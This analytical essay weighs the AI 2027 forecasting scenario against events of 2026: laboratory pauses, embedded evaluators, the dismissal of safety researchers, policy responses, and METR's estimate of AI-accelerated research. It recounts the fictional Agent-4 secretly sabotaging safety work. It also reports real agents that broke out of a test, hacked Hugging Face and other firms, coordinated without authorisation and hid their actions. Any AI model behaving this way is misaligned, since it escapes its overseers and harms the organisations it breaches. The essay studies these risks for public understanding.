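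Dean thought research secrets were even more exposed than weights. He estimated that a month's most valuable ideas would fit into a few kilobytes of text, which an employee could memorise. He said a thief would need about a million times less data than for weights, though his own figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes make it two billion times less. He suggested that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough. He expected about 2,000 people at the leading company to have access to important secrets in 2026, and about 1% of them, or 20 people, to be leaking to China. These numbers are guesses, based partly on the Manhattan Project. If they are even roughly right, Anthropic's redactions keep its roadmap from the public and smaller competitors but not from the Chinese government.

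How much a thief would gain by stealing a model depends on which models companies have released. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best freely downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, so stealing a released model gains a few months at most. An unreleased model like Agent-2 in AI 2027 is worth much more, because outsiders can't use it or learn from its answers. In the scenario, Chinese leaders think they may get only one chance to steal a model, so they wait for one better than Agent-1. The longer real companies hold back their strongest models, the more reason a government has to wait in the same way.

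## How laboratories and governments responded to danger signs, 2025–2026

In AI 2027, the first strong evidence that an AI is working against its makers appears in September 2027 and stays inside OpenBrain. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when engineers add random noise to them, which suggests they had been secretly sabotaging the work. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. The safety team asks in a memo to stop using Agent-4. Company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

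In AI 2027, a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

All of this is still in the future as of December 2026. But companies and governments have already had to respond to less capable AIs that behaved dangerously, and much of that response was public.

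### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic seemed committed to the race. Mowshowitz drew that message from a January essay by Amodei, which he described in *On The Adolescence of Technology* as saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June, Amodei wanted mandatory government testing for several dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

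In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked several companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April.

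These incidents became public about 15 months before the leak in AI 2027, but they were of a different kind. Agent-4 hides its sabotage so that it can design a successor to serve its own goals, and it never tries to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought an escape was possible but less likely, since people would probably notice it and the AI could gain more by staying trusted. METR's August investigation found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

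The difference affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for openness. A company that suffers a break-in can detect it and tell the public, and Hugging Face did so four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In AI 2027, nobody outside OpenBrain could have detected the signs described in the memo. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, though it could have refused.

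Staff of leading AI companies had already signed a public statement asking for a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a saved copy of the signatures. The statement had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, and 1,386 by early October. One signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, described it as asking the US government to pace AI development and guessed that 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies had signed.

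On 12 September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists the proposal's three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. In AI 2027, the companies that have fallen behind ask for a slowdown, and the leading company, OpenBrain, uses its influence with the president to defeat them. In 2026, one of the two leading companies made the request, and the other agreed.

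The companies also took precautions. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* covers the measures Amodei announced on 30 November in the second part of his essay.

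| Precaution | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models, August | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, August | Several weeks | New Claude models came out in September |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models, September | Until OpenAI was confident in its safeguards | By mid-November METR was due to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
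| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No new date announced at the time | The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came out a day later, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work falls short |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to help build its successors | 14 days per model | Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days |

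Anthropic's six-week delay is the most impressive of these because no incident forced it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Epoch AI's scores, rivals have taken about seven to fifteen weeks to match a leading model, so six weeks is roughly 40 to 85% of a typical lead. But delaying pretraining doesn't take a product off the market, and the company can use its chips for other work meanwhile. Anthropic says the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

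Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weaker measure, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and says his company may lengthen it.

None of this had visibly slowed AI development by November. Using data from mid-August to late October, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News reported that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR's data can't show the effect of the longer pretraining delay, which came after the period they cover.

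### Outside evaluators

Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. Apollo Research is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, Goodfire is analysing models during training, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

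Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. In that scenario's slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it five times as many experts as before. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictions and gather enough evidence to shut the model down. Before the slowdown, OpenBrain has only about ten alignment researchers with access to its secret models, so six more would be a substantial addition.

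Their access is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

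The restriction on conversations matters because the memo in AI 2027 comes from employees. An outside evaluator who can talk to worried staff may learn about such a memo without anyone leaking it. Apollo won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme didn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He later wrote, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the laboratories in general weren't giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

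### Three dismissals

In the AI 2027 scenario, the company OpenBrain needs security clearances for its staff in May 2027. It sidelines or fires some people who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

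OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part. It also mentioned a further breach of trust but didn't describe it.

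Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, as the three warned in an open letter. The dismissals are the closest parallel in 2026 to the scenario's treatment of safety staff, though OpenAI acted months earlier than OpenBrain and not as part of a government clearance programme.

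The ability to monitor AI thinking is also central to AI 2027. From March 2027, Agent-3 no longer reasons entirely in readable text, and overseers soon struggle to follow what its successor is doing. The slowdown ending reverses that change, but the more readable Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with the 70 times Agent-4 could manage. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Balesni had publicly backed a proposal for the industry to avoid unreadable reasoning before his dismissal. OpenAI says it agrees that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry.

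In AI 2027, the public learns about the danger from one anonymous leak, but in 2026 hundreds of employees signed a statement under their own names, and researchers openly criticised their employers. Korbak had written that he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. His dismissal makes that freedom look less secure, but AI 2027 was too pessimistic about how much the public would hear from insiders this early.

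### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Mowshowitz noted that it had been described as "morally binding" and wrote that it gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Such agreements still carry legal risk because competition law restricts deals between rivals. In November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

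The accord is much weaker than AI 2027's Oversight Committee, which gives officials a vote on whether to keep using a particular model. But the committee is formed a year later than the accord, in response to a leak about an AI that outperforms every human researcher. The president's view matches the scenario more closely. In the scenario's race ending, OpenBrain's leaders argue that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and the president agrees. In September 2026 the real president took the same position, against the public advice of the leading companies' chief executives.

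Other parts of government acted sooner than they do in AI 2027, where Congress begins its investigation after the October 2027 leak. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In his second essay, Amodei asks for less than a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and the 60- to 90-day wait.

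The United States and China also started talking earlier than they do in AI 2027. In the scenario, Chinese diplomats propose arms control in August 2027 and the United States ignores them. In the slowdown ending, the two countries still cannot agree on anything that December. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The two countries have agreed only to talk. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had condemned Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. AI 2027 predicted that China would want a slowdown because it was behind, but so far its state press has opposed the idea.

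AI 2027's most specific prediction about China for 2026 appears to have failed. In the story, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. It gives a group led by DeepCent almost half of the country's AI computing power and sends over 80% of new chips to a huge site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By the end of the year, Chinese companies are sharing model weights and dividing work among their data centres.

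No such merger has become public, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek still release competing models under their own names. The earliest stage, in which companies only exchange ideas, could happen in secret. Concentrating most new chips at one site would be much harder to hide, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say major data centres are hard to miss.

### How much early caution proves

Real companies have behaved more cautiously and openly than OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral when the committee debates Agent-4, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked for legal limits on his own company. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of how the model behaved. Both companies also gave access to outsiders who could embarrass them.

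A sceptic could reply that companies lost little progress by being cautious in 2026. If AI doubles the speed of research, a company that stops all research for two weeks loses four weeks of progress at the old pace. At Agent-4's fiftyfold speed-up, it would lose almost two years. The loss is smaller under Anthropic's 14-day rule than in a complete stop because older models keep working, but it would still rise steeply as each new model contributed more. A company willing to wait two weeks today might refuse to do so in the scenario's October 2027.

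Anthropic's policy supports the sceptics. The company won't commit to pausing without a significant lead, so it remains free to continue in the situation the Oversight Committee faces, where a rival is two months behind. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. OpenBrain's leaders use much the same argument against stopping Agent-4.

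Anthropic did more than its policy promises when it delayed its next model in November, with rivals only a few months behind. Early caution can also change what people know when the hard decision comes. If evaluators are already inside the company, a warning like the one about Agent-4 might reach people without a financial stake months before a leak. This is a better reason for optimism than the pauses, but it depends on evaluators getting more access than OpenAI has given them.

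What laboratories and governments did in 2026 is therefore evidence against AI 2027's account of a secretive company, but much weaker evidence about how the committee would vote. The vote is decided by the same narrow margin in both endings, so the scenario itself doesn't treat the race as inevitable.

### What a slowdown would do to the forecasts

A long, deliberate slowdown would make some of the forecasts impossible to score. The AI Futures Project's forecasts from August 2026 assume that nobody deliberately holds AI back. If governments stopped the largest training runs in early 2027 and no Automated Coder arrived by 2029, Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition wouldn't have been met.

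The original AI 2027 scenario predicts how people will behave as well as what the technology can do. A slowdown in early 2027 would make its account of the race wrong, but it wouldn't show whether AI could have automated coding by March if companies had not slowed down.

Scoring forecasts only in cases where nobody slows down would bias the results. Suppose that, without intervention, AI would automate coding by the end of 2028 in 60 of 100 possible futures. Fast progress causes more alarming incidents, so governments intervene in 40 of those 60 futures but in only 5 of the 40 slower ones. AI then automates coding by the end of 2028 in 20 of the 55 futures without a slowdown, or 36%, and a forecaster who had correctly said 60% would look far too confident.

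Short pauses are easier to account for when scoring a forecast. If a company stops all progress for six weeks, a scorer can allow six extra weeks. The known pauses of 2026 were mostly partial, and other companies kept working, so the right allowance is probably shorter than their stated lengths. These pauses couldn't account for a year-long error in a forecast.

Forecasters could prevent later arguments by stating now what would count as a slowdown, such as a halt of three months or more in frontier training at both leading companies. They would also need a public measure of progress to check whether a slowdown was real. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help pace AI development. If perplexity fell during a supposed pause, that would suggest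 progress had continued, but it wouldn't capture gains from later training, which have driven much of the recent improvement in agents.

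## November 2026: the METR report and the return to 2027

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Until then, outside forecasters had mostly been guessing. The estimate was so high that five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts back to 2027. Most critics accept that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but they disagree about how much of the change is due to AI. Most of METR's evidence is secret.

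### What METR found

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and training efficiency, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant.

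METR explains that a large acceleration would have been surprising. Improvements get harder to find and depend partly on growing computing power, so progress could speed up a lot only if some other input grew very fast. After seeing the internal data, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks and still disagreed among themselves.

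The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of that organisation. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics.

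METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. Anthropic published its own figure of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

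The confidence interval shows how precisely the scores determine the change in growth, but not whether the index measures the right thing. METR therefore gave a wider range and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, or Anthropic's growth before late 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were.

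METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that AIs working on their own would soon contribute more.

In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as faster progress for the whole company.

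### From METR's estimate to the scenario

Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027.

The 1.7 figure is for overall progress, whereas the scenario's progress multiplier covers only software. If software and computing power each account for half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1). Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold therefore takes much more than making engineers 1.7 times as productive.

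By this simple method, the real world in October 2026 matched January 2027 in the story, so it was about three months ahead of the story, not five. The table shows results from the same method under other assumptions.

| Growth relative to the old rate | AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | When AI 2027 reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 80% | 1.7 | January 2027 |
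| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | End of 2026 |
| 1.3 (near the low end of METR's range) | 80% | 1.2 | Early 2026 |
| 3 (near the high end) | 80% | 2.6 | Spring 2027 |

METR's range therefore extends from about eight months behind the scenario to about six months ahead. The central estimate is ahead under either method, but the evidence is much too imprecise to support a lead of exactly five months.

### Why AI can be ahead of the scenario and still behind it

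In August, the AI Futures Project had judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. That doesn't contradict the November assessment that they were ahead, because most of the August measures concerned how far AI had come, while METR estimated how fast it was moving.

A rough calculation shows how this could have happened in 2026. In AI 2027, AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 1.9 at the end of the year, which multiplies the speed of overall progress by 1.25 and then 1.45. The December 2025 model put the real-world software multiplier at only about 1.1 (1.05 for overall progress). Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as one estimate for May, and METR's figures imply 1.7 for October.

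If the speed-up rose steadily between those dates, the first nine months of 2026 brought about 11.8 months of progress at the old pace, compared with about 11.9 in the scenario. So real progress could have become faster than the scenario's by October without reducing the lag that built up in 2025. If it stayed faster, the lag would shrink from then on.

METR also studied one company's scores on well-specified tasks, whereas the August grading covered a wider set of predictions. Some of these predictions, such as the size of training runs, could stay behind schedule no matter how fast Anthropic's models improve.

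The source of the speed-up also differs from the scenario's. In AI 2027, overall progress roughly doubles in March 2027, once Agent-3 has taken over all coding. At Anthropic, people still direct the work and AI mainly assists them. If METR is right, the scenario underestimated how much AI assistants speed up research. Alternatively, METR may have credited AI with gains that had other causes.

### The new forecasts

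The AI Futures Project published its update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", on 10 November. The six authors said they had written it quickly because the subject was urgent, and that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, unless someone substantially and deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that a TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

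| Forecaster | Earlier median | November median for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | SAR around the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder in January 2029 | 2027 |
| Lifland | SAR around 2030 | 2027 |

Lifland's earlier date comes from a post that Mowshowitz quotes, in which Lifland also said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Halstead's two dates are for different milestones, but a SAR must be able to code as well as an Automated Coder. His median for a SAR therefore can't have been earlier than January 2029, which means he moved it by at least a year.

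In November 2026, Lifland's median year for a SAR became 2027. This wasn't really a return to 2027 for him, because in April 2025 it had been his most likely year but not his median, which is a much less confident forecast.

The authors used several simple extrapolations, then ran the existing AI Futures Model with the same input ranges and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

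| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in software research speed per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback-loop model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
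| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods and the one based on staff estimates are cautious in that they don't assume AI will speed up research still further. The research-taste method assumes progress stays at its recent rate and still gives a date in 2027. But staff estimates of productivity could be far too high. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd also extended Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

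The agreement between methods is only modest evidence for the dates, because much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overrate their AIs or its recent growth was unusual, several of the dates will be too early.

The February date needs particular caution. Even Kokotajlo's August model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, so the date is based only on simulations that were very unlikely under that model. In the median simulation of this group, AIs had already reached the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with what people saw that autumn. OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, and METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by AIs useful.

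Selecting simulations this way also means trusting the new estimate much more than the old model. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A forecaster who had given the speed-up a 4% chance would raise that to 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.096), or about 27%, after the report. To be confident in the speed-up, the forecaster would need stronger evidence or would have to conclude that the old model was wrong.

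The authors concluded that it had been wrong. They considered different inputs and changes to the model's structure as explanations but couldn't settle on one. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because this meant the speed-up had grown less steeply than in most of the simulations they had kept. Two estimates from the same year can therefore noticeably change the predicted date.

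### Other explanations for the acceleration

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in the growth of training compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, data and researchers. METR listed non-AI causes among the reasons its estimate might be too high, but it had seen internal records of several of these inputs and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

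What the 1.9 figure means for 2027 depends heavily on what caused the acceleration. If money caused it, Anthropic would have to keep raising its spending ever faster to accelerate again, and the result could be steady progress. If AI caused it, the next model should speed up research further without extra money, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.

Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. After the METR report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that the leading score on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Only OpenAI's models began improving faster then, and Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by a factor of about two, and Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration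 to coding agents, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) supports part of this argument. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

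Each explanation predicts a different trend in Anthropic's scores. If Anthropic sped up once because of a new training method, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new, steeper rate. If it was only catching up, growth should slow now that it has reached the front. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should bend upwards as each model helps to build the next. METR mentioned signs that some growth rates had risen further, which favours the last explanation, but too little of the data is public to judge how strong those signs are.

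A third possibility is that progress jumped once, mainly because the Mythos models are bigger, which could happen without AI doing more of the research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump when Mythos arrived and growth 1.63 times as fast afterwards, also fitted the data quite well. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, the speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 1.7.

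Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out, and dprkay agrees that a jump alone isn't a sufficient explanation. But on dprkay's graph, two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

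### Task lengths at OpenAI and Google

Naam's main objection is that AIs still fail at fairly short tasks in real research. In September, OpenAI published how often its agents succeeded at internal tasks of different lengths for each month from January to July. Google released similar data for one period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI extended its figures in November. From these data, Naam estimates that AIs succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

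The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Even so, a projection of METR's time horizons based on capability scores is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizon in the original AI 2027 graph is more than 100 times too long.

Part of the gap was predictable. METR timed skilled programmers who didn't know the particular code, and an expert who knows it might finish up to ten times faster. AI 2027's forecasters had also warned that their horizons might not carry over to real work. These reasons don't explain a 33-fold gap, though, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

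But short horizons don't show that METR overestimated the speed-up, because its estimate doesn't use task lengths. An engineer might give agents 20 one-hour tasks, spend ten minutes checking each result and throw half away. She would get ten hours of work for a little over three hours of her own time. Agents that often fail can still be very useful when someone can check their work quickly, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI assistance.

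Researchers also tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so success rates on real tasks of a given length could rise slowly even while agents take over more of the work. Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's come from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data. Naam calls that omission irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

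His objection is more damaging to the forecast of a SAR in 2027, since a SAR has to do the whole job without people. If AIs' 16 minutes at OpenAI corresponds to 33 times as long on METR's scale, their horizon on that scale is about nine hours. In April, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one working year, which is almost eight doublings away. To reach that by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double about every 1.8 months. Kokotajlo had estimated four months per doubling.

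The forecasters had already decided by August that horizons were a poor guide and had given more weight to coding uplift. They may be right, but Naam's data are a reason to doubt that uplift will keep growing at its recent rate. At some point, the need for people to direct and check agents limits how fast the work can go, unless the agents can reliably do much longer tasks.

### What outsiders can check

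METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It said the removals meant the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for a question this important.

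METR saw no evidence that a lack of new methods, computing power or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months, a period that covers most of 2027. But its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

METR could still be right despite the secrecy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them match his. He added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time and may have had mixed feelings about the result, which could attract investors but also regulators.

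Access to secret material also let METR correct Anthropic's public account. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from a figure in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

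The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in practice, but Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

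McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy. An analysis that separated AI's contribution from those of staff, experiments and data would help to settle the argument with Imas and Garicano, though it would still come from the company under examination. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

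### How other forecasters responded

Mowshowitz thinks the dates moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation, even though past observations are noisy and a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

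He was also puzzled that the report surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Many forecasters had expected less, including Greenblatt, who estimated 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have believed the companies sooner, but they had good reason to wait for METR, since the companies' earlier evidence was mostly estimates by their own staff.

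In November, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave three days of talks about the situation and discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By Mowshowitz's account, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

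Christiano described what could happen within a year, whereas the AI Futures Project said a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. A SAR would not necessarily take over, and an AI might do serious damage before it could replace every researcher. Under both forecasts, 2027 could be dangerous, but Christiano's is not a second estimate of when a SAR will arrive.

Mowshowitz objects to any plan that assumes there is more time than this, and to any that fails if the crucial events come after 2027. He considers it a realistic but unlikely possibility that humanity will lose control of its future in 2027.
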